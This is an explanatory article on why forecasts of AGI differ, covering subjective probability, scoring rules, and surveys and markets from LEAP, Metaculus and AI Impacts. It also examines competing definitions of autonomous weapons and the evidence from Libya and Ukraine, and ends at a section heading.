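# Why forecasts of AGI and autonomous weapons are uncertain, and how to weigh unlikely AI catastrophes

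## What does a forecast of AGI claim, and what do current forecasts say?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most or all cognitive work, though forecasters define the exact threshold differently. Researchers, companies and forecasting groups publish estimates of when AGI will arrive, which as of November 2026 range from 2027 to almost the end of the century. The dates matter to governments and companies partly because many AI researchers see some chance that advanced AI will lead to catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. There is a similar dispute about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. States disagree about which weapons fit this definition, so it is uncertain even which autonomous weapons exist today.

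### What "50% by 2050" means

A forecast of the chance of AGI by 2050 is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly someone believes a claim, given their evidence. It can't be calculated from past frequency because AGI has never arrived before. A probability of 20% can be read as meaning that the forecaster would be equally happy to win a prize if the event happens or to win the same prize if they draw a red ball from an urn in which 20 of the 100 balls are red. Two people can hold different probabilities without either having made a mistake in arithmetic, but each person's probabilities must be consistent. For example, anyone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 must give it at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2060.

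A forecast that pairs a year with a percentage gives one point on the curve $F(t)$, the probability that AGI exists by year $t$. The median is the year in which $F(t)$ reaches 0.5, and the quartiles are the years in which it reaches 0.25 and 0.75.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) whether most panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people whose past forecasts, mostly of short-term geopolitical events, were unusually accurate). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave such agreement an 80% chance. Assuming it does happen, the experts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

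Half of the probability therefore lies outside the years 2039 to 2065, and AGI in 2036 would not show that the panel had been wrong. The first quartile is 11 years before the median and the third is 15 years after it, and in a distribution skewed this way the single most likely year usually comes before the median. The 2050 median is also conditional on AGI arriving this century, which the panel gave an 80% chance. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median falls somewhere between those years. This calculation is rough because it multiplies medians of separate answers.

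A forecast also needs resolution criteria, the written conditions that settle whether the event has happened. LEAP goes by the majority opinion of its own panelists, which is a practical way to settle a vague question but is easy to misreport. A discussion under *Introducing LEAP* records one case. The institute had presented the answers to an earlier question as an ordinary probability, and after criticism it restored the original wording: the average expert thinks that 23% of panelists will say that AI in 2030 most closely matches a "rapid" progress scenario. This is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress, because an expert could be certain that progress will be slow and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

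### Grading a forecast, and using one

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

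Scoring rules reward both calibration and informativeness. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ if it rains and $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$ if it stays dry. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

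The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. The same 80% forecast scores $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$ if it rains and $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.61$ if it does not.

Under both rules, forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes $p$ and reports $q$, the expected Brier penalty is $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$. Its slope with respect to $q$ is $2(q-p)$, so the penalty is smallest at $q = p$. The logarithmic rule distinguishes more sharply between confident errors. Suppose two forecasters give a disaster probabilities of 1% and 0.1% in a given year. If the disaster happens, their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.998, almost the same, while their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. If it doesn't happen, their scores are close under both rules. Even ten years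 without the disaster favour the second forecaster by odds of only about 1.1 to 1, which is one reason small probabilities of catastrophe are so hard to check.

Most forecasts of AGI are also hard to grade, because the event they concern hasn't happened yet. The intermediate points help a little, since someone can grade the LEAP panel's early quartile in 2039 without waiting for 2100.

Probabilities inform choices through expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a cyclist owns a £600 bicycle and thinks there is a 5% chance that a thief will take it this year. The expected loss is 0.05 × £600 = £30, so insurance at £45 costs more than it returns on average. The cyclist may still buy it if losing £600 at once would leave them with no way to get to work. It is much harder to decide whether expected value should also guide choices about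 very small chances of very large disasters.

### Forecasts as of November 2026

Several other groups supply most of the commonly cited dates. Metaculus, a website where volunteers enter forecasts and see the combined result, has run two AGI questions since 2020. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets four conditions, including robotic ability, and Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* is less demanding. AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI venues, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest survey.

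The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gives the group's newest numbers. Company leaders mostly give dates in interviews and public statements. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports the view of Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (Redwood Research) examines the prediction by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

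| Who | What event | Median or range | Date of forecast | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks, at no more than 5 times the human cost; most panelists agree | 2050 (quartiles 2039 and 2065) | April–May 2026 | If it happens before 2100, which the median expert gives 80% |
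| LEAP superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | Same | 2047 | April–May 2026 | Same, also 80% |
| Metaculus forecasters | "First general AI": four conditions, including robotics | October 2032 | July 2026 | None |
| Metaculus forecasters | "Weakly general AI": a lower bar | August 2028 | July 2026 | None |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones | Likely during 2027 | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
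| AI Futures Project, Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 | Same |
| AI Impacts survey, via Portfolio | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than humans | 2042 | December 2024, published September 2026 | None reported |
| AI Impacts survey, via Portfolio | Every occupation becomes automatable | 2098 | Same | None reported |
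| Demis Hassabis, via Tom's Guide | AGI, without a stated test | 2028 or 2029 | 2026, after May | Researchers first solve continual learning, memory and reasoning |
| Anthropic, via Redwood Research | "Powerful AI", more intelligent than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields | By early 2027 | 2025 | None |

The AI Futures Project's figures moved furthest in the shortest time. In April 2026 its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for an easier milestone, the automation of software engineering at a leading AI company, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their estimates only slightly (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, then still gave a 50% chance of the Superhuman AI Researcher arriving before 2029. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts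 Eli Lifland's own median at about 2030 at that point, and by 10 November it had moved to 2027.

Most of the November change came from one document. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published their conclusions on 5 November. They estimated that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI models themselves. The AI Futures group converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration attributable to AI. Less than three months earlier, the probability of an acceleration that large by November had been under 4% in even the group's most aggressive model, so the group changed its views.

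It is less clear how far outsiders should revise their own forecasts. METR said that it would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and few people can check the estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Zvi accepts the direction of the update but thinks the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat under 50%. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict the fast forecasts. It reports that between June and October, the length of real research task that OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario implied. Naam and METR could both be right, because METR estimated the pace of development at one company and Naam looks mainly at the length of tasks that AI completes at two others.

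The AI Futures forecast also assumes that companies won't deliberately slow down, though its authors hope they will and call for an industry-wide pause. If companies do slow down, 2027 could pass without a superhuman researcher, and nobody would learn whether the forecast was any good.

The median forecast on Metaculus followed a different pattern, moving later during 2025 and then hardly changing. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that in 2020 the median put the first general AI 50 years away. In August 2025 the median was July 2032, with quartiles of November 2027 and December 2041. In late October 2025 a page for another Metaculus question, by Anthony (2020), displayed it as June 2033. By February 2026 it was 2033, two years later than it had been a year before. Longterm Wiki has a reading of September 2032 from March 2026, and Metaculus's list of AGI questions gave October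 2032 on 26 July. All these readings predate the METR report.

The median forecast for the weakly general question has slipped more. In December 2024 it was December 2026, with quartiles of September 2025 and October 2029. By July 2026 it was August 2028, so the event was still about two years away. Some of this slippage is automatic, because when a year passes without the event, the probability forecasters had placed on that year has to move to later ones. Drawing straight lines between the December 2024 quartiles and removing everything before July 2026 gives a new median around spring 2029, more than half a year later than the actual one. On this crude calculation, the slippage is compatible with forecasters having become slightly more optimistic about the pace of progress, even though it looks like a loss of confidence.

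Published researchers' forecasts have moved towards earlier dates. Portfolio gives the AI Impacts medians for machines that outdo humans at every task as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. The 2023 figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers and assumed that science continues undisrupted. The latest round has 1,580 usable respondents, from a response rate of about 10%. It probably includes too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. More importantly, the respondents answered in December 2024 and the survey came out in September 2026, so the results don't reflect how researchers responded to developments in between.

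Hassabis has shortened his forecast faster than the other company leaders here. In December 2025 he said five to ten years, in May 2026 around 2030 or possibly sooner, and later in 2026 two to three years. He has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the subject seriously. 80,000 Hours notes that company leaders have commercial reasons to sound bullish, but also see the next generation of systems before anyone else. Anthropic's date is the earliest in the table. Redwood Research judged that prediction unlikely to come true, and had to make it more precise before anyone could test it.

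Part of the spread in the table comes from people forecasting different events, as the 56 years between the two AI Impacts rows suggest. But in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, also often reach very different conclusions. They point out that defence planners prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on how likely each one is. This raises the questions of why informed people arrive at such different numbers and what everyone else should do while they disagree.

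## How much do AGI forecasts depend on what counts as AGI?

Informed people give such different dates for AGI partly because they are often forecasting different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. First a company builds a system with the relevant abilities, then organisations use it widely, and at some point it changes productivity, employment or national security on a large scale. They point out that an AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

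It isn't clear how far apart the stages will be. After US factories adopted electricity, manufacturing productivity took another two to four decades to rise. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, which shows that software can spread quickly, but it may still take years to change how firms work. Economists seem to expect a gap. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes a survey in which 69 economists gave an average 14% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI that completes years of research in days. Even in that case, they expected 59.3% of working-age Americans to be in the labour force in 2030, compared with about 61.9% at the time of the survey.

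Not all disagreement about AI's effects comes from this gap, though. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So the two groups seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and much less about how that would affect jobs.

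### One survey, two dates

The best evidence that wording matters comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey AI Impacts ran in October 2023 and published in a journal in 2025. The team gave different versions of its questions to random subsets of the respondents. One group of 1,714 researchers forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A group of 774 forecast "full automation of labor", defined as when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work, such as jury service, where being human is an inherent advantage.

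The researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outdo people at every task and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. The 69-year gap is very odd, because occupations consist of tasks. Machines that outdo people at every task should also be able to do every job, so full automation of labor should, if anything, come first.

The AI Impacts team writes, "We do not know what accounts for this gap". It offers several possible explanations, some of them only in the 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*:

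- Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that machines would be among the last to take over. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious.
- Only the version about tasks asked respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. This could explain most of the gap only if many researchers expected a collapse lasting decades.
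- Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The jobs they named as last to go count against this, because the most common category was computing and mathematics.
- Respondents may have dated adoption despite the instruction. The 2022 questionnaire from AI Impacts (2022) asked how likely it was that full automation "will happen" within 10, 20 or 50 years, which invites that reading.

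The last explanation seems the most plausible of the four, partly because Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake. Their review describes the 2116 figure as requiring economic deployment, although the question specified the opposite. Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers who then checked it did not catch the mistake. A respondent hurrying through a long survey could easily have misread the question too.

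The calculation may also have widened the gap. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The team fitted a smooth curve to each set, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. About half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. They gave no probabilities for years after 2073, so their contribution to a 2116 median comes from the shape of the fitted curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

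Averaging can also turn a modest difference of opinion into a large difference in dates. Suppose 55% of respondents are sure that machines will be able to do every job by 2045, and 45% are sure that this can't happen before 2150. The averaged curve passes 50% by 2045. If the proportions are reversed, it stays at 45% until at least 2150. A shift of ten percentage points in the sample therefore moves the date at which the curve reaches 50% by more than a century. Real answers are less polarised, but the survey shows a similar pattern. The dates given under the two wordings are ten years apart at the 10% level (2027 and 2037) and 69 years apart at the 50% level.

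The gap has appeared in every edition, starting with the 352 researchers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

| Survey taken | Every task (50%) | Every occupation (50%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 (first published as 2059) | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The newest gap between the two measures is the smallest so far, but according to Portfolio the team still can't explain it. The measures moved in opposite directions between 2016 and 2022. Since then both have moved earlier, so the recent shift in opinion looks real even though the dates are unreliable.

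There is some reason to prefer the earlier date. AI Impacts also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Extrapolating from the 2023 answers gives a median of 19 more years, which is much closer to the 24 years forecast for all tasks than to the 93 years for all occupations. But the extrapolation ignores any acceleration and relies on the same researchers' impressions. The 50% date for all tasks also depends on the format of the question. It was 34 years away for respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years, and 17 years away for those who gave years for fixed probabilities. The 2047 date is therefore probably uncertain by decades, even without considering whether AI researchers are good forecasters.

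### What would settle the question

Detailed resolution criteria remove some of this ambiguity, but they vary widely between forecasting groups. LEAP's criteria cover professional work, while Metaculus's rely mostly on exams and demonstrations and require a single system to pass all four parts of each test. Nobody has run any of these tests in full, so any estimate of how current systems would do is partly a guess.

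| Test | Clause | Would current systems pass? |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP's AGI | Commercially available | Yes, for example OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| | Beats the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks | Very unlikely |
| | Costs at most five times as much as human labour | Probably, on most tasks the system can do at all |
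| Metaculus, "first general AI" | Passes a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it | Unknown |
| | Assembles a complex model car from instructions | Probably not |
| | Scores at least 75% in every subject of a 57-subject exam, and 90% on average | On average, yes, since OpenAI's o1 in 2024; in every subject, uncertain |
| | Solves 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Probably |
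| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Passes a text-only Turing test | Probably |
| | Scores 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Probably |
| | Reaches the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics after training on fewer than ten SAT papers | The score, yes, since GPT-4 in 2023; the limit on training data is hard to verify |
| | Explores all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Uncertain |

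Sarma and colleagues say that Metaculus sets a lower bar than many definitions of AGI, and that narrow, checkable targets probably pull its dates earlier. They are right about office work, since passing an exam is much easier than outperforming nine out of ten lawyers at nearly everything lawyers do. But Metaculus also requires a robot that can build the model car, and LEAP doesn't require a robot, so an AI could take over most desk jobs without meeting Metaculus's criteria. Neither test is simply an easier version of the other, so some of the difference between Metaculus's 2032 and LEAP's 2050 presumably reflects who is answering.

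Some of the Metaculus clauses could also delay a result for reasons unrelated to ability. Companies train models on huge amounts of web text, so it would be hard to show that a model had seen fewer than ten SAT papers. The 57-subject exam has known errors in its answer key, particularly in virology, so a system could miss the 75% mark in a subject by giving correct answers. The forecast for weakly general AI is partly a forecast of whether somebody will run the test and how strictly Metaculus will read the rules.

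LEAP's definition requires a system to meet the standard in every occupation, so one that met it in 299 out of 300 would fail. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey from 2019, used a less strict definition that required machines collectively to beat the median worker at more than 90% of all economically relevant tasks. Under that definition, there could still be whole occupations that AI couldn't do. The Forecasting Research Institute's own standard also varies, as a footnote to its 2026 results replaces the 90th-percentile professional with "top human performance", which is a higher bar.

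AI progress is easiest to measure in software work, and current systems don't clearly meet LEAP's standard even there. In May 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours. The median LEAP expert expected AI to reach the same success rate on eight-hour tasks by 2030. Newer models probably do better than the Mythos preview, but LEAP's definition also covers accountants, editors and every other mainly non-physical job.

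### Has AGI already arrived?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. His hint doesn't resolve any of the forecasts in the table above, because neither LEAP nor Metaculus relies on companies' judgements.

Researchers who are given the same definition of AGI and have access to the same products can still disagree about whether it already exists and when it might arrive. In early October the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that performs a broad range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed,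 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought it impossible. The poll is too small to show much about the field as a whole.

### When a vote share became a probability

LEAP avoids some of these arguments by letting its own panel decide what has happened. Its question asked what percentage of panelists would choose each of three descriptions of progress (slow, moderate and rapid) at the end of 2030. This format led to the 2025 error, when the Forecasting Research Institute presented a predicted vote share of 23% as a probability.

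The vote share and the probability can be far apart. Let $p$ be an expert's probability of rapid progress, $a$ the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and $b$ the share that would choose it anyway if it didn't. The expected share is

$$s = pa + (1-p)b.$$

Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.15 = 0.225$, or about 23%. Another expert could also reach about 23% by giving rapid progress a 29% chance and expecting 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and nobody to choose it if it doesn't. Readers can't tell from the published average which of these views the experts held.

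*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) describes this problem and compares it to asking what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a particular volcano has erupted. Bouchard argues that anyone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer 100%, because the experts will all agree afterwards. That would be the best answer if forecasts were graded by absolute error. But titotal, a pseudonymous blogger who wrote a longer analysis, points out that LEAP uses squared error, so the best answer is the expected share. For the volcano, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the expected share is 51%, the same as the probability.

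The institute's interpretation therefore works for events that everyone will recognise, but rapid AI progress isn't one of them. In the "slow" scenario, AI handles about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Bouchard considers this extremely ambitious for 2030. A LEAP report co-author replied that some people thought it had already happened. A panel with views that far apart will probably disagree whatever happens.

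It is also unclear which question the panelists answered. The descriptions ran to more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. The institute defended the format because it lets researchers score the panel later, and said the error had no large effect on the report's main findings. That assessment seems fair, since the error concerned one of 18 questions. By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the report and its announcement.

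The correction can't recover what the experts believed about AI progress. titotal suggests asking experts directly how likely that progress is, and adding separate questions about how the panel will vote. LEAP's 2026 question about AGI is better than the 2025 one because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree AGI exists, but the answer still depends on beliefs about both AI and the panel.

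### Is there a single threshold to forecast?

A more basic objection is that there may be no particular moment when AGI arrives. AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others, and Sarma and colleagues accept that this unevenness may persist. They cite one attempt to measure general ability across ten areas of human cognition, in which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with serious weaknesses in long-term memory. Because this score is an average, two systems could both score 57% while having almost no strengths in common.

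"All tasks" remains a coherent threshold however uneven progress is. If $T_i$ is the date when AI first outperforms people at task $i$, then AI has outperformed people at every task by the latest of these dates, $\max_i T_i$. A threshold of 90% of tasks is just as precise. For example, suppose AI first outperforms people at nine of ten tasks between 2024 and 2034, and at the last in 2070. The 90% threshold falls in 2034 and the 100% threshold in 2070. When progress is this uneven, the choice of threshold can change the forecast date by decades.

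This reply is correct, but the all-tasks date still isn't very useful, because the last task might be obscure and most of the effects of AI would come earlier. Sarma and colleagues note that AI could become dangerous in cybersecurity or biological research before it meets any definition of AGI. They also describe exercises from 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. A government worried about cyberattacks would do better to ask for a forecast of AI's ability to carry them out than to wait for an AGI date.

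Experts still disagree a lot when the questions are more specific. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) asked experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. The median expert gave this a 60% chance, but a quarter gave it about 81% or more and another quarter about 30% or less. Across all the survey's questions, roughly half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

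## Have autonomous weapons already arrived?

Experts on autonomous weapons disagree about the present as well as the future. Some think armed forces have used such weapons for decades, while others point out that nobody has publicly proved that a machine chose and killed a human target. Both groups could be right, because they use different definitions and ask for different kinds of evidence.

### Four weapons, three definitions

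The most detailed definition is in the US Defense Department's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Under this directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator is watching and can stop. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is intended to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but every tank of a particular model doesn't.

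Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the current version of the Pentagon's directive drops the word "human" before "operator". This makes little difference, since the directive defines an operator as a person. More importantly, the policy doesn't require a human to approve each attack, although Horowitz (2025) notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite such a requirement. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and US diplomats have said the phrase is deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation. In mid-2026 the White House told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but it doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December.

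The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has used a broader definition since at least 2021, under which a weapon is autonomous if it selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A person activates the weapon, and it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile. That person doesn't know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where.

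The third definition comes from a group of government experts who meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. An earlier draft had only "select and engage", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes the addition of "identify" as one of the most debated issues of a week of talks in 2025. Each added function narrows the definition, because a weapon must perform all of them to count.

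In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a final text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair explains shortly before the definition's adoption that it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. If the people planning an attack select a particular formation, they have chosen the target. If they give the system only a category and it decides which objects in that category to attack, it falls within the definition.

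Applying these definitions to four weapons gives the following results. Some of them are judgements, particularly in the last column.

| Weapon | US directive | Red Cross | UN expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine that explodes under pressure | No, because the directive exempts mines | Yes, in a rudimentary form | Probably not, because it doesn't identify anything |
| Ship's close-in defence gun, in automatic mode | Yes, under an operator's supervision | Yes | Yes |
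| Loitering munition that searches an area for radars | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drone that finishes its attack after losing its radio link | No, if it can only pursue the target its operator chose | Probably not, on the same condition | No, on the same condition |

The landmine is the oldest of the four, and the definitions disagree about it most. It kills whoever steps on it, without anyone deciding to kill that person, which is what worries the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) about newer weapons. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) endorses the UN definition but calls on states to add a ban on autonomous weapons that the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person can trigger. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines uses the same phrase.

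Close-in defence guns are much less controversial. The US Navy's Phalanx, which entered service in 1980, uses radar to find incoming missiles and can fire at them without waiting for the crew, who might have only seconds to react. The Pentagon counts such guns as autonomous but exempts them from the special review by senior officials that most autonomous weapons need. The exemption applies only if an operator supervises the gun and it defends a crewed ship or a base against objects, not people.

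Loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack, also predate the current debate. Israel's Harpy could detect and destroy enemy radars on its own in the early 1990s. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Harpy as arguably autonomous under the US definition. "Arguably" seems too cautious if the operator gives it only an area and a type of radar signal, because a type of target isn't a specific group.

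The drone is the hardest case because the answer depends on its software. If an operator marks a tank and the drone keeps following it after the link fails, a human chose the target. But if the drone can switch to another vehicle when it loses sight of the tank, it is choosing its own target. One drone could therefore count as an autonomous weapon while another that looks identical does not, and a software update could change whether a drone counts.

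The definitions also treat unused abilities differently. Anduril, a US arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still approve each strike. The Pentagon could call the Altius semi-autonomous because its definition of that category depends on intended use. On the UN chair's reading, the drone could count as autonomous unless it is designed so that it cannot attack without approval. Countries that agree on all the facts about a weapon could therefore still disagree about whether it is autonomous.

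### Was the 2015 open letter right?

In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers published an open letter through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. They wrote that deploying autonomous weapons would be "practically if not legally" feasible "within years, not decades", and called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They gave the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet pre-defined criteria. Their definition excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions.

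The letter doesn't specify what would count as its forecast coming true, so whether it was right depends on how we read it. If any weapon that selects and attacks targets on its own counts, the letter wasn't a forecast, because Phalanx and the Harpy already existed. It makes more sense to read it as a claim about small, cheap drones that use AI to recognise a wide range of targets. "Years, not decades" then suggests a deadline of about 2025, or 2035 on a generous reading.

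By that standard the researchers were probably right. By 2025, drones could navigate, recognise vehicles and hit them without a radio link, and it would be surprising if nobody could combine these abilities in one weapon. But the letter forecast what would be feasible, so only repeated failures to build such weapons could have refuted it, even if no government had used them for a decade. The researchers also gave no probability, so a scoring rule can't measure their accuracy or overconfidence.

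"Autonomous Weapons: An Open Letter from AI & Robotics Researchers" (2015) also made a bolder prediction, that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for every significant military power to mass-produce. Small armed drones are already that common, but most still have human pilots. The prediction looks plausible but hasn't come true yet.

### Evidence from Libya and Ukraine

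The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people comes from a March 2021 report by a UN panel that monitored the arms embargo on Libya. The panel described fighting in 2020, when forces aligned with the government in Tripoli pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. It wrote that convoys and soldiers were hunted down by uncrewed combat aircraft or lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

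The panel didn't establish that a robot had killed people without orders for the first time, although many news stories concluded this. Because its account uses the word "or", it doesn't specify which weapon attacked which convoy. The panel also didn't identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2, or show that the drone chose its own targets in any particular strike. A munition can attack without a data connection after a human has chosen its target. STM, the manufacturer, says that an operator carries out the Kargu-2's precision strikes, though it has obvious reasons to say so. The report is good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, but weak evidence that it selected a target there.

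The evidence from Ukraine is more recent and somewhat stronger. In February 2025, Russia deployed a loitering munition called the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence describes as autonomous. According to Just Security, the V2U can fly where jamming blocks radio control and can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets without an operator. If this is accurate, the V2U meets all three definitions. But the claim comes from Russia's enemy, and it is only about what the weapon can do, not how often, if ever, Russian forces have let it choose targets.

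The difference between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be small. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. The drones could adjust their course after losing the signal, use onboard cameras to identify and prioritise targets, and detonate on impact. But operators selected the final targets on their screens, so the attack was semi-autonomous under the US definition.

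Armies have a strong incentive to automate the last part of a drone's flight, because that is when jamming is most likely to cut the link to its operator. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. These drones pursue targets that a human has chosen. They already carry a camera and a processor, so letting them choose targets as well would mostly take new software and a change of policy.

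In a joint statement, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots refer to growing reports that armies are testing, integrating and deploying autonomous weapons. This is fair if it means that weapons with these abilities are in service. But there is still no well-documented public case of a drone using AI to pick out and kill a person without a human having chosen that target.

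### Why outsiders can't tell who approved a strike

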